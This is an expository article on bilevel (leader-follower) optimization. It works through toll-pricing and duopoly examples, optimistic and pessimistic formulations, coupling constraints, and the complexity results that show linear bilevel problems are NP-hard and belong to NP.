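# Solving bilevel (Stackelberg) optimization problems: the main methods and where each one fails

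## What a leader-follower problem is

Bilevel optimization is the part of mathematical optimization that deals with two decision makers, a leader who chooses first and a follower who sees her choice and then does whatever is best for himself. The leader therefore has to anticipate his response when she chooses. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. It comes up wherever one party sets the terms and another adapts to them, such as when a firm prices its goods, a regulator writes the rules of an electricity auction, or the police decide which smuggling routes to block. *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization* (Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, 2026) treats all of these as instances of one mathematical problem.

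### A toll-setter and her drivers

Suppose drivers can travel between two towns on a free road that costs each of them 10 euros in time and fuel, or on a faster road that costs 6 plus any toll an agency charges. With a toll of 1, everyone takes the fast road and the agency earns 1 per driver, but with a toll of 5 no one takes it and the agency earns nothing. The best toll is 4, which makes the two roads equally expensive. Roch, Marcotte and Savard (2018), in *An approximation algorithm for Stackelberg network pricing*, show more generally that a single toll road can earn the difference in cost between a driver's cheapest trip with infinite tolls and the cheapest trip with no tolls. With several toll roads, that difference is only an upper bound.

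At a toll of exactly 4, the driver is indifferent between the two roads. If he then takes the free one, there is no best toll, because the agency can always earn more by raising a toll below 4 slightly closer to 4. Whether a best toll exists therefore depends on how the driver breaks ties. It also depends on the free road, since without it the agency could raise the toll without limit. For this reason, *A Catalog of Formulations for the Network Pricing Problem* (2021) assumes a toll-free path for every pair of origin and destination.

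Tolls on the same route also limit one another. In a small example from Roch and colleagues, the driver's route crosses two toll roads and costs nothing apart from the tolls. Avoiding only the first toll road costs him 11, avoiding only the second costs 7, and avoiding both costs 4. The tolls must then satisfy T₁ ≤ 11, T₂ ≤ 7 and T₁ + T₂ ≤ 4, so the agency can collect at most 4, for instance by charging 2 on each road. In a real network with many origins and destinations, the number of such conditions grows quickly. Labbé, Marcotte and Savard set out that larger problem in *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Highway Pricing* (1998).

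More recent work accounts for congestion. Drivers then settle into a Wardrop equilibrium, where no driver can cut his own cost by switching routes. Anjos and Neto (2026), in *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*, found a formulation that stays effective on a 74-node network derived from Eastern Massachusetts, where an earlier one solved no instance within the half-hour limit. That is a small road network, which suggests how hard these problems are. The hardest instances were those with no legal cap on the tolls.

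### Where the problem comes from

Von Stackelberg's own example, from 1934, was a market with two firms, which Salas (2024) works out in full in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. Both firms make the same good at unit cost c, and the price p₀ − α(q₁ + q₂) falls as their total output grows. If they choose their outputs simultaneously, as Antoine Augustin Cournot had assumed in 1838, each produces (p₀ − c)/3α and earns (p₀ − c)²/9α. If firm 1 instead chooses first, it knows that firm 2 will respond with q₂ = (p₀ − c − αq₁)/2α. Substituting that response into firm 1's profit gives (p₀ − c)q₁/2 − αq₁²/2, which peaks at q₁ = (p₀ − c)/2α. The leader then earns (p₀ − c)²/8α, more than under Cournot, and the follower earns half as much as the leader. The economist Eric Maskin, commenting on the English translation of von Stackelberg's book, notes that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium,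 the standard solution concept for games played in sequence, by many years.

The idea entered mathematical programming in 1973, when Bracken and McGill published *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* and used the formulation to find the cheapest mix of weapons. *An Explicit Solution to the Multi-Level Programming Problem*, an early George Washington University report, credits Candler and Townsley with defining "multi-level programming". In 1977 Candler and Norton, in *Multi-level programming and development policy*, combined a government's choice of policy with the economy's reaction, tested this approach on a model of Mexican agriculture, and adapted the simplex method to handle two objectives at once. According to Beck and colleagues, Bialas and Karwan proposed a vertex search in 1978, and in 1981 Fortuny-Amat and McCarl replaced the follower's problem with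 its optimality conditions, which is still the usual approach when that problem is convex. By 1992 Hansen and colleagues could solve linear problems with 250 leader variables, 150 follower variables and 150 follower constraints. Progress was slower on problems where the follower makes whole-number decisions. Moore and Bard published a branch-and-bound method for these in 1990, but there was little computational progress until DeNegre and Ralphs returned to the problem in 2009. *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* traces today's methods for linear and convex followers back to the work of the 1980s.

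### The formal problem

The leader chooses a vector x from a set X and wants F(x,y) to be small. The follower chooses y from a set Y and wants f(x,y) to be small. (A player who maximizes, like the toll agency, minimizes the negative.) The leader's constraints are G(x,y) ≥ 0 and the follower's are g(x,y) ≥ 0. The problem is then

minimize F(x,y) over x ∈ X and y, subject to G(x,y) ≥ 0 and y ∈ S(x),

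where S(x), the **response set**, contains every y ∈ Y that minimizes f(x,y) subject to g(x,y) ≥ 0. "Minimizes" means globally. A reply that merely beats its neighbours does not belong to S(x), and this becomes a serious matter once the follower's problem is nonconvex.

The same condition can be written using the follower's **value function** φ(x), the best objective value the follower can reach once x is fixed. Then y lies in S(x) exactly when y is in Y, g(x,y) ≥ 0 and f(x,y) ≤ φ(x). The last inequality is hard to use because there is seldom a formula for φ, and computing it at a single x means solving the follower's problem.

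A pair (x,y) is **bilevel-feasible** if it meets every constraint of both players and y ∈ S(x). The older literature calls the set of these pairs the inducible region. A leader's constraint that involves y is a **coupling constraint**. The follower ignores it when choosing y, and if his choice violates it, the leader cannot use that x.

Dropping the condition y ∈ S(x) leaves the **single-level relaxation**, in which the leader picks both x and y subject to all the constraints. Many papers call it the high-point relaxation. Every bilevel-feasible point is also feasible for the relaxation, so its optimal value is a lower bound on the true one. Even when both players want the same thing, the relaxation can have optimal solutions that are not bilevel-feasible, as an example from Beck and colleagues shows. Both players maximize y. The leader has 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and the coupling constraint y ≤ 3/2; the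 follower has y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1 + x and y ≤ 3 − x. In the relaxation, every x from 1/2 to 3/2 is optimal, with y = 3/2. But at x = 1 the follower would choose y = 2, which violates the leader's constraint. Only x = 1/2 and x = 3/2 solve the bilevel problem, although the bound happens to be exact here.

### Optimistic and pessimistic versions

The formulation above lets the leader choose y from within S(x). This is the **optimistic** version: an indifferent follower picks whatever suits her best. In the **pessimistic** version he picks whatever hurts her most, and the problem becomes

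minimize over x ∈ X the maximum of F(x,y) over y ∈ S(x), subject to G(x,y) ≥ 0 for every y ∈ S(x), and S(x) not empty.

The last condition is needed because a maximum over an empty set is minus infinity by convention. Without the condition, any x to which the follower has no reply would be optimal for a minimizing leader. When the follower's best reply is always unique, the two versions coincide.

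How much the optimistic assumption matters depends on whether the leader can break ties herself. She can in the toll problem. Roch and colleagues observe that slightly lowering each toll on the chosen path makes the driver strictly prefer it and loses almost no revenue, so the leader can get close to the optimistic value even if the driver wouldn't break ties in her favor. But if some part of y never enters the follower's objective, no choice of x will make him prefer one value of it to another, and the leader may never achieve the optimistic value in practice.

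A pessimistic problem can be rewritten as an optimistic one with the same optimal x, a result that Zeng published in 2020. Beck and colleagues use it to qualify the pessimistic version's reputation for being harder. In the rewritten problem, the leader chooses x together with a trial reply ȳ that is feasible for the follower. An adversary then picks the worst y for the leader among the feasible replies that serve the follower at least as well as ȳ. A poor trial reply only gives the adversary more replies to choose from, so the leader does best to choose a ȳ that is optimal for the follower, which limits the adversary to S(x). The pessimistic version is therefore not a fundamentally new kind of problem, though the rewriting does not make it easy to solve.

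### The running example

Beck and colleagues take the following problem from Thomas Kleinert. The leader minimizes x + 6y subject to x ≥ 0 and −x + 5y ≤ 12.5. The follower maximizes y subject to

y ≤ 2x,  y ≤ 6 − x,  −x + 6y ≥ −3,  x + 3y ≥ 3.

The follower wants y as large as possible, so he chooses the smaller of his two upper limits, y = min(2x, 6 − x). His reply rises along y = 2x until x = 2, then falls along y = 6 − x. The other two constraints determine the values of x for which he has a reply. On the rising branch, x + 3y ≥ 3 becomes 7x ≥ 3, and on the falling branch, −x + 6y ≥ −3 becomes 7x ≤ 39, so x must lie between 3/7 and 39/7.

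The coupling constraint −x + 5y ≤ 12.5 removes the middle values of x. Where y = 2x, it requires x ≤ 25/18, and where y = 6 − x, it requires x ≥ 35/12. The bilevel-feasible set is therefore two separate line segments, although every function in the problem is linear. On the first segment, x runs from 3/7 to 25/18 and the leader's objective is x + 12x = 13x, so she wants x to be small. On the second, x runs from 35/12 to 39/7 and her objective is x + 6(6 − x) = 36 − 5x, so she wants x to be large.

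| Point (x, y) | Leader's value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| (3/7, 6/7) | 39/7 ≈ 5.57 | the optimum |
| (25/18, 25/9) | 325/18 ≈ 18.06 | far end of the first segment |
| (35/12, 37/12) | 257/12 ≈ 21.42 | near end of the second segment |
| (39/7, 3/7) | 57/7 ≈ 8.14 | local optimum on the second segment |
| (3, 0) | 3 | optimum of the relaxation, not bilevel-feasible |
| (3, 3) | 21 | the follower's actual reply to x = 3 |

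A leader who solves the relaxation and trusts it will choose x = 3 and expect a value of 3. The follower will then choose y = 3, giving her 21, nearly four times the 39/7 she could have had. Any method that improves a solution by small steps will move to the point in the fourth row, (39/7, 3/7), and stop there once it reaches the second segment.

### The linear programming behind the methods

When both players have linear objectives and constraints, the solution methods rely on a few facts about linear programs. In n variables, a vertex is a feasible point where n linearly independent constraints hold with equality. For example, (3/7, 6/7) is a vertex of the relaxation because y = 2x and x + 3y = 3 both hold there. If a linear program has an optimal solution and its feasible region has a vertex, then at least one vertex is optimal, so it is enough to search the vertices, of which there are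 finitely many.

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, keeps track of vertices through bases. First turn each inequality into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable. Given m equations in more than m nonnegative unknowns, a basis is a choice of m unknowns whose columns of coefficients are linearly independent. Set all the other unknowns to zero and solve. If nothing comes out negative, the result is a vertex. For the follower in the running example at x = 1, the equations are

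y + s₁ = 2,  y + s₂ = 5,  6y − s₃ = −2,  3y − s₄ = 2.

The system has four equations in five unknowns, so each basis leaves out one unknown. Leaving out s₁ gives y = 2 with the other slacks at 3, 14 and 4, which is the follower's optimum. Leaving out s₄ gives y = 2/3, the lower end of the follower's range. Leaving out s₂ gives y = 5 but s₁ = −3, so that basis is infeasible. A pivot swaps one unknown in the basis for one outside it, and the simplex method makes a sequence of pivots that never worsen the objective.

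Every linear program also has a dual. For a fixed x, write the follower's problem as: minimize dᵀy subject to Dy ≥ r, where r absorbs everything that depends on x. The dual attaches a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint and reads: maximize rᵀλ subject to Dᵀλ = d and λ ≥ 0. For any feasible y and λ,

dᵀy − rᵀλ = λᵀ(Dy − r) ≥ 0,

because multipliers and slacks are both nonnegative. The dual value can therefore never exceed the follower's own objective value, a fact known as weak duality. Strong duality adds that if both problems are feasible, both have optimal solutions and the gap between them is zero. The gap is a sum of products, each a multiplier times the slack of its constraint, and none of the products is negative. So it closes only if every product is zero. This is complementary slackness: a constraint with room to spare has a zero multiplier, and a constraint with a positive multiplier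 is tight.

In the running example the follower minimizes −y, and the dual condition on his four multipliers is λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 + 6λ₃ + 3λ₄. It does not contain x. As Beck and colleagues point out for linear followers in general, the leader's decision enters only the dual objective, which here is

−2xλ₁ + (x − 6)λ₂ + (x − 3)λ₃ + (3 − x)λ₄.

Setting λ₁ = 1 and the other multipliers to zero gives a dual value of −2x. This equals −y when y = 2x, so these multipliers certify the reply y = 2x for every x from 3/7 to 2. Beyond x = 2, setting λ₂ = 1 and the rest to zero certifies y = 6 − x. The dual also shows when the follower has no feasible reply. Raising λ₄ by 1 and λ₁ by 3 keeps the multipliers feasible and changes the dual objective by 3 − 7x. If x is below 3/7, that change is positive, and repeating it increases the dual value without limit. Any feasible y would put an upper bound on the dual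 value, so no feasible y exists.

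## Checking that the model has a solution

A linear program has an optimal solution, is infeasible, or is unbounded, and a solver reports which. A linear bilevel problem has the same three possible outcomes, but the cause of infeasibility or unboundedness is harder to find. It often lies in the follower's problem, or in whether a constraint is assigned to the leader or the follower. Most solution methods assume that an optimal solution exists.

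### A feasible set shaped like a roof

In an example from Beck and colleagues, the leader chooses x between 0 and 2 and wants y to be small. The follower wants y to be large, subject to y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1 + x and y ≤ 3 − x. The pairs (x, y) that satisfy all the constraints form the shape of a house, with its floor at y = 0, walls at x = 0 and x = 2, and a roof that rises from (0, 1) to (1, 2) and falls to (2, 1).

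The follower always chooses a point on the roof, so the roof is the bilevel-feasible set. This set is not convex because the roof is bent. For example, the midpoint of (0, 1) and (2, 1) is (1, 1), which lies inside the house, below the roof. The leader's best points are the two ends of the roof, (0, 1) and (2, 1), each with value 1. The single-level relaxation also lets her choose any point on the floor, where the value is 0. If the roof were 10 units higher, her true optimum would be 11 and the relaxation would still give 0, so the relaxation's bound can be arbitrarily bad.

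### Why some optimum is a vertex

The roof consists of two sides of the house, and both optimal points are corners of it. This is true of linear bilevel problems in general. Suppose for now that there are no coupling constraints and that the constraint polyhedron, the set of all pairs (x, y) that satisfy every constraint, is bounded and not empty. The follower minimizes dᵀy subject to Cx + Dy ≥ b. The argument, which Beck and colleagues base on Bard's 1998 textbook, starts from the follower's dual:

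maximize (b − Cx)ᵀλ subject to Dᵀλ = d, λ ≥ 0.

Since x enters only the objective, the dual has the same finitely many vertices λ¹, …, λˢ for every x, and at least one of them is optimal. So

φ(x) = the largest of (b − Cx)ᵀλ¹, …, (b − Cx)ᵀλˢ.

Each of these terms is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the value function, as their maximum, is piecewise linear, convex and continuous. In the house, with multipliers λ₁ for the floor and λ₂ and λ₃ for the two slopes of the roof, the dual condition is λ₂ + λ₃ = 1 + λ₁. The only vertices of the dual feasible set are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which give φ(x) = max(−1 − x, x − 3). The graph of φ is the roof upside down, because the follower minimizes −y.

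A face of a polyhedron is the part where some chosen constraints hold with equality, such as a side, an edge or a corner. Take a bilevel-feasible pair (x, y) and a dual vertex λᵏ that is optimal at x. By complementary slackness, every constraint with a positive multiplier in λᵏ holds with equality at (x, y), so the pair lies on the face defined by those constraints. Conversely, at every point of that face the gap between the follower's objective and its dual is zero, so y is an optimal reply. Each dual vertex thus contributes one face, possibly empty, and the bilevel-feasible set is the union of these faces. In the house, the vertex (0, 1, 0) contributes the left slope and (0, 0, 1) the right.

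The leader now minimizes a linear objective over finitely many bounded faces of the constraint polyhedron. On each face the minimum occurs at a vertex, which is also a vertex of the whole polyhedron. The best of these vertices is optimal for the leader, so under the assumptions above, the problem has an optimal solution at a vertex of the constraint polyhedron.

With coupling constraints, the same reasoning applies to the smaller polyhedron they leave, except that all the faces may now be empty. If the constraint polyhedron is bounded, the problem is then either infeasible or has an optimum at a vertex, as in the running example. All this requires the follower's problem to be linear with continuous variables. If the follower's variables are integers, even the optimistic version can lack an optimum, and if the follower's problem is nonconvex, φ can behave much worse.

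### Whose constraint is it?

If we add the requirement y ≤ a to the house, the effect depends on the value of a and on which player has to obey it.

| Extra requirement | Bilevel-feasible set | Leader's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| none | the whole roof | (0, 1) and (2, 1), value 1 |
| leader must ensure y ≤ 3/2 | two pieces, x ≤ 1/2 and x ≥ 3/2 | (0, 1) and (2, 1), value 1 |
| leader must ensure y ≤ 1/2 | empty | none |
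| follower must obey y ≤ 1/2 | the line y = 1/2 | every x from 0 to 2, value 1/2 |

For a between 1 and 2, the leader's constraint removes the top of the roof and leaves two separate pieces. For a below 1, it removes the whole roof, although the relaxation still has feasible points. If the follower has to obey the constraint instead, he stops at 1/2 and the leader does better than she did originally. The relaxation is the same whether the constraint belongs to the leader or the follower, so solving it will not reveal that a constraint is on the wrong level.

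A constraint belongs in the follower's problem if the follower takes it into account when making a decision, as drivers do with a speed limit. A regulator's target for total emissions belongs in the leader's problem, because no individual driver considers it when choosing a route.

Benson proved in 1989 that only coupling constraints can split the feasible set of a linear bilevel problem into separate pieces. Coupling constraints therefore allow new feasible sets, but not new sets of optimal solutions, as Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues showed in *On Coupling Constraints in Linear Bilevel Optimization* (2024). They give the follower an extra variable ε ≥ 0, which must be at least as large as the violation of every coupling constraint. This variable does not affect the follower's objective, so his choice of y does not change. The leader's objective includes a penalty κε, and because the problem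 is optimistic, ε takes the smallest value that covers the violation. If κ is large enough, the new problem has the same optimal solutions as the old one.

In the earlier example, where both players maximize y under the roof and the leader must keep y ≤ 3/2, κ must be above 1. With the penalty, she maximizes y − κε, which is 2 − κ/2 at the top of the roof and 3/2 at height 3/2. She therefore prefers the top and violates the constraint if κ is below 1, but chooses a correct solution, x = 1/2 or x = 3/2, if κ is above 1. The theorem also requires the original problem to have a solution. If it has none, the penalized problem may still have one, but with a positive ε. In the house with a = 1/2, she would choose an end of the roof, where ε = 1/2.

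Henke and colleagues proved only that a suitable κ of moderate size exists. Lefebvre and Schmidt then showed how to compute one in polynomial time. In *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, Schmidt (2026) presents this result as settling the question. Theorems for problems without coupling constraints therefore apply more widely than they might seem to.

### Constraints that look irrelevant

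Tightening a constraint in a bilevel problem can change the optimum, even if the constraint is slack at the original optimum and that optimum still satisfies the tightened version. In an ordinary optimization problem with a unique optimum, the same change leaves the optimum where it was, and solvers rely on this when they tighten the bounds on variables before they start.

In an example from Beck and colleagues, the leader minimizes x subject to x ≥ 0 and the coupling constraint y ≥ x/2 + 1. The follower minimizes y subject to y ≥ 2x − 2 and y ≥ 1/2, and so chooses the larger of the two bounds. This reply satisfies the leader's constraint only when x ≥ 2, so the optimum is (2, 2). Suppose a preprocessing routine then raises the follower's bound from 1/2 to 1, because x ≥ 0 and y ≥ x/2 + 1 together imply y ≥ 1. This removes no feasible point of the relaxation, and the bound is slack at (2,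 2) both before and after the change. But at x = 0 the follower now replies with y = 1, which satisfies the leader's constraint with equality, so the optimum moves to (0, 1).

The routine applied the leader's constraint to the follower, who does not have to obey it. Raising the follower's lower bound on y to 3/4 would have done no harm, because y = 3/4 is still too small to satisfy the leader's constraint at x = 0. So even if one tighter bound leaves the solution unchanged, tightening it further may still change it.

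Call a constraint irrelevant if every optimal solution of the bilevel problem satisfies it. Macal and Hurter found in 1997 that adding any irrelevant constraint to the follower's problem leaves those solutions optimal if and only if every optimal solution of the single-level relaxation also solves the bilevel problem. The condition is sufficient because the follower's decision in the relaxation's optimum is then already a best reply. An extra constraint that this reply satisfies only removes the follower's other options, and the leader still cannot do better than the relaxation. Problems that meet the condition need no bilevel method, since solving the relaxation is enough, but Beck and colleagues note that most bilevel problems do not meet it.

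The old optimum may still be a local optimum. In *Dependence of Bilevel Programming on Irrelevant Data*, Dempe and Lohse prove that it is if the added constraint is continuous and slack there, and if the follower's original response set is inner semicontinuous at that point, meaning that when x moves slightly, the follower still has an optimal reply close to the old one. In the example above, (2, 2) remains a local optimum after the tightening. Dempe and Lohse also construct a follower's problem with three equally good replies at x = 0, far apart, only one of which remains best when x moves. In that problem, adding a constraint that is slack at the leader's optimum destroys even local optimality. They also show that adding a variable to a linear follower's problem can make the leader's solution no longer globally optimal, which is a risk for methods that start from a small model and add variables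 as they go.

### Followers who can improve without limit

If the constraint polyhedron is unbounded, solving the relaxation may say nothing about the bilevel problem. Let the leader maximize x + y with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, and let the follower maximize ty subject to y ≥ x, where t is a fixed number. The relaxation is unbounded whatever t is. The bilevel problem has three different outcomes:

- If t is negative, the follower chooses y = x and the leader's optimum is (2, 2).
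- If t is zero, every feasible y is optimal for him, and in the optimistic version the leader's objective is unbounded.
- If t is positive, he can always improve by raising y, so he has no best reply to any x and the problem is infeasible.

In the last outcome, the reported infeasibility comes from the follower having too few constraints, but it is easy to mistake for a conflict between constraints.

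For a linear follower, a small linear program detects whether the follower's problem is unbounded. It minimizes dᵀΔy over all directions Δy with DΔy ≥ 0 and every component of Δy between −1 and 1. If the optimal value is negative, the follower can move in the minimizing direction forever, staying feasible and improving his objective. Because the leader's x does not appear in this program, the follower's problem is then unbounded for every x at which he has a feasible choice, and the bilevel problem is infeasible. If the optimal value is zero, the follower has an optimal reply whenever he has a feasible one. Beck and colleagues credit the test to Fischetti and colleagues, who published it in 2018.

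The usual remedy is to bound the constraint polyhedron, but this may not be enough when there are coupling constraints. If the follower maximizes y subject to y ≥ 0 and only the leader requires y ≤ 1, the polyhedron is bounded, but the follower still has no best reply because the leader's constraint does not apply to the follower's problem.

### When the follower is indifferent

An exercise in Beck and colleagues' book shows how much ties can matter even in a linear problem. The leader minimizes x + 2y with x ≥ 0. The follower's objective does not depend on y, so he will accept any y that satisfies

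3x + 2y ≤ 20,  x + 2y ≤ 12,  x − 2y ≤ 4,  0 ≤ y ≤ 5.

In the optimistic version, the leader chooses x = 0 and the follower chooses y = 0, as she would prefer, so the objective she minimizes is 0. If he chooses y = 5 instead, its value is 10. In the pessimistic version, her best choice is x = 6, at the other end of her range, where the constraints leave him only y = 1 and her objective value is 8. This is worse than the 0 she could get at x = 0, but it doesn't depend on which response the follower chooses.

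The pessimistic version can also fail to have an optimum. In an example that Beck and colleagues take from a 2015 book by Dempe and co-authors, the leader minimizes x² + y and the follower minimizes −xy with y between 0 and 1. The follower chooses y = 0 if x is negative and y = 1 if x is positive, and is indifferent at x = 0. The optimistic optimum is (0, 0), with value 0. The pessimistic version assumes the follower chooses y = 1 at x = 0, so the leader's value is x² for negative x but 1 at x = 0. The leader can get arbitrarily close to 0 by choosing a small negative x, but no choice gives exactly 0.

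The jump occurs because x multiplies y in the follower's objective, so a tiny change in x can reverse his preference. If the follower's problem is linear and x enters only its constraints, as in the linear problems of earlier sections, his response set changes continuously and the leader's worst case does not jump. When there is no optimum, she can accept a choice whose value is within some tolerance of the best possible value. With a tolerance of 0.01, x = −0.1 is good enough.

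### Solving the pessimistic version

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, survey the available methods. One of them, which Wiesemann and co-authors published in 2013, applies when the follower's feasible set does not depend on x. It protects the leader against every reply that comes within ε of being optimal for the follower, as well as against the optimal ones. Suppose the leader needs g(x, y) ≤ 0 for all such replies, and the follower minimizes h(x, y). For each possible y, at least one of two things must then be true: either g(x, y) ≤ 0, or some other choice z is better for the follower than y by at least ε. The method combines these into one inequality,

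λ(y)·[h(x, z) − h(x, y) + ε] + (1 − λ(y))·g(x, y) ≤ 0,

with a weight λ(y) between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum is at most zero, at least one of the two terms must be too. The result is a single-level problem, but with a constraint for every possible y, and Wiesemann and co-authors solve it with an iterative procedure.

This approach restores an optimum in the example with the jump. For a negative x, the follower comes within ε of his best value with any y below ε/|x|, so the leader's worst case is x² + ε/|x|, as long as |x| is at least ε. With ε = 0.002, her best choice is x = −0.1, which guarantees her a value of 0.03. As ε shrinks, the best x and the guaranteed value both move towards 0. Here the extra protection worsens her guaranteed value only slightly, and it also covers a follower who optimizes slightly carelessly.

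The alternative, Zeng's reformulation as an optimistic problem with a trial reply ȳ and an adversary, has exactly the same set of optimal x, so it has no optimum when the original has none. In the same example, the leader would set ȳ = 0 and choose a negative x, and her value would again jump at x = 0.

For linear problems, *On Coupling Constraints in Pessimistic Linear Bilevel Optimization* (Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) extends the rewriting to coupling constraints, which in the pessimistic version must hold for every optimal reply. Each coupling constraint gets its own adversary, who chooses the reply that comes closest to violating it. Since the adversaries do not interact, adding up their objectives merges them into a single follower. The penalty κε then removes the coupling constraints, leaving an optimistic linear problem to which all the standard methods apply. This problem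 is larger than the original because the new follower has one copy of the old follower's variables for each coupling constraint.

Penalty methods and a modified vertex search also exist for the linear case. There was little evidence for the penalty methods when Liu and colleagues wrote. One paper reported no numerical results, and another tested its method on two simple examples.

### Questions to settle before choosing a method

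Solving the small linear program above shows whether a linear follower's problem is bounded. If the problem is unbounded, the constraint added to fix it has to be a limit the follower really faces. An invented bound, however loose, will determine the follower's response and therefore the leader's solution.

A leader's constraint that involves the follower's variables y belongs in the follower's problem if he would respect it even when doing so worsened his objective. Otherwise it is a coupling constraint, and a feasible relaxation no longer guarantees that the bilevel problem is feasible. The same test applies to any bound that software derives automatically.

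If the follower has an optimal reply, it is unique when his feasible set is convex and his objective is strictly convex in y. If the follower's problem is linear, he may have several optimal replies for some x and only one for others.

If the follower can have several equally good replies, the optimistic version is reasonable when he has a reason to choose the one the leader prefers, or when the leader can win him over with a small concession, as the toll agency can. Otherwise it is worth solving both the optimistic and pessimistic versions, because the difference between their optimal values is the most the leader can gain from the follower's goodwill. The pessimistic version should also include an explicit requirement that the follower has a reply. Henke and colleagues found this condition missing from the 2013 paper by Wiesemann and co-authors.

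## Why these problems are hard, and which ones are not

A computer can solve a linear program with thousands of variables in seconds, but it may be unable to solve a linear bilevel problem of the same size. Complexity theory explains why and identifies special cases that can be solved quickly.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions. For a bilevel problem, the question is whether the leader can achieve a value of α or less, and asking it for different values of α narrows down the optimum. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the questions that polynomial-time algorithms can answer, including the same question for linear programs.

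The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, if some of a hundred given numbers add up to exactly 1,000, finding them may take a long search, but once they are found, adding them up proves that the answer is "yes". A question is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard question, and most experts believe that none exists.

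The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP. Its problems involve deciding whether there is an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds. A chess player faces a similar problem when she looks for a move that wins whatever her opponent replies. Even if someone shows her the move, she still has to go through the replies to confirm that it wins.

### A follower who forces a choice between 0 and 1

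Many hard problems are linear programs with the added condition that some variables must be 0 or 1. A linear follower can impose that condition. Let the leader choose x between 0 and 1, and let the follower maximize y subject to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. His reply is

y = min(x, 1 − x),

which rises to 1/2 at x = 1/2 and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. If the leader has the coupling constraint y = 0, those two values are her only choices. A large enough penalty on y in her objective can do the same job without a coupling constraint.

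Adding one such y for each 0-1 variable turns any linear program with 0-1 variables into a linear bilevel problem of about the same size. A fast general method for linear bilevel problems would therefore solve all those programs quickly, so linear bilevel optimization is NP-hard.

### A knapsack problem as a bilevel problem

Ben-Ayed and Blair (1988), in *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming*, apply this device to the knapsack problem. Given whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a limit B, the task is to choose the numbers with the largest total that does not exceed B. In the bilevel version the leader maximizes

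a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − M(y₁ + … + yₙ)

subject to a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ B and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, and the follower sets each yᵢ to min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). Ben-Ayed and Blair prove that the leader's optimum consists of zeros and ones if M is larger than the square of the largest aᵢ.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the limit is 10. The best choice is 3 + 6 = 9, since 5 + 6 exceeds the limit. Once the follower's reply is substituted in, the leader's objective is a convex function of x, so it reaches its maximum at a vertex of her feasible set, which is a bounded polyhedron. At most one xᵢ is a fraction at a vertex, and if one is, the total is exactly 10. There are four vertices with a fraction, and the table compares them with the correct answer.

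| Leader's choice (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Total | Value with M = 37 | Value with M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| (0, 1, 5/6) | 10 | 3.83 | 9.17 |
| (1, 1/5, 1) | 10 | 2.6 | 9 |
| (0, 4/5, 1) | 10 | 2.6 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 1/3) | 10 | −2.33 | 8.33 |

The leader chooses correctly when M = 37, just above 6² = 36, but when M = 5 she does better by taking five sixths of the last number.

The general bound on M follows from the same reasoning. At a fractional vertex, the other chosen numbers and the limit are integers, so aⱼxⱼ is also an integer and xⱼ is at least 1/aⱼ away from 0 and 1. Rounding xⱼ down to 0 removes a penalty of at least M/aⱼ and worsens the rest of the objective by less than aⱼ, so it improves the objective whenever M is at least aⱼ².

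The knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers are large. If B is small, dynamic programming solves it quickly by working through every total up to B. A problem that remains NP-hard even with small numbers is called **strongly** NP-hard, and a proof that bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard has to start from a different problem.

Beck and colleagues give a proof by Marcotte and Savard that starts from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₆ is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, that clause becomes

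x₁ + (1 − x₄) + x₆ ≥ 1.

The leader chooses x subject to these inequalities and minimizes the sum of the follower's replies yᵢ = min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). This sum can be zero exactly when some true-or-false assignment satisfies every clause. Setting every xᵢ to 1/2 always satisfies the inequalities, because each left-hand side is then 3/2, but it makes the replies sum to n/2. All the coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, so the difficulty does not come from large numbers.

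### From hardness to NP-completeness

Jeroslow gave the first proof of NP-hardness in 1985, as a by-product of studying problems with any number of levels. Ben-Ayed and Blair describe their own proof as a simpler one for a special case of his little-known result, and Bard gave another in *Some properties of the bilevel programming problem* (1991). In 1992 Hansen, Jaumard and Savard proved strong NP-hardness even when the two players' objectives are exact opposites. Two years later Vicente, Savard and Júdice showed that even checking whether a given point is a local optimum is NP-hard.

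The question also belongs to NP, but proving that takes a separate argument. Ben-Ayed and Blair had called it NP-complete because a known reformulation turns it into a mixed-integer program. That reformulation needs a big-M constant, however, and no one had shown that a constant with polynomially many bits always exists. Buchheim looked for a proof and found only a 1998 claim by Deng, which relied on an unpublished manuscript. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (Buchheim, 2026) gives the missing proof, first published in 2023, and shows how to compute a valid constant in polynomial time.

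Buchheim's certificate is a basis of the follower's linear program. Checking it takes three steps:

1. Compute the reduced costs of the basis, which are the rates at which the follower's objective would change if he brought in an unknown from outside it. They do not depend on x. If none is negative, the basis is optimal for him at every x where it is feasible.
2. Write down the conditions on x and y: the basis is feasible at x, y is feasible and gives the follower the same objective value as the basis, the leader's constraints hold, and her objective is at most α.
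3. Solve these conditions. They are all linear, so a linear programming algorithm can tell in polynomial time whether any x and y satisfy them.

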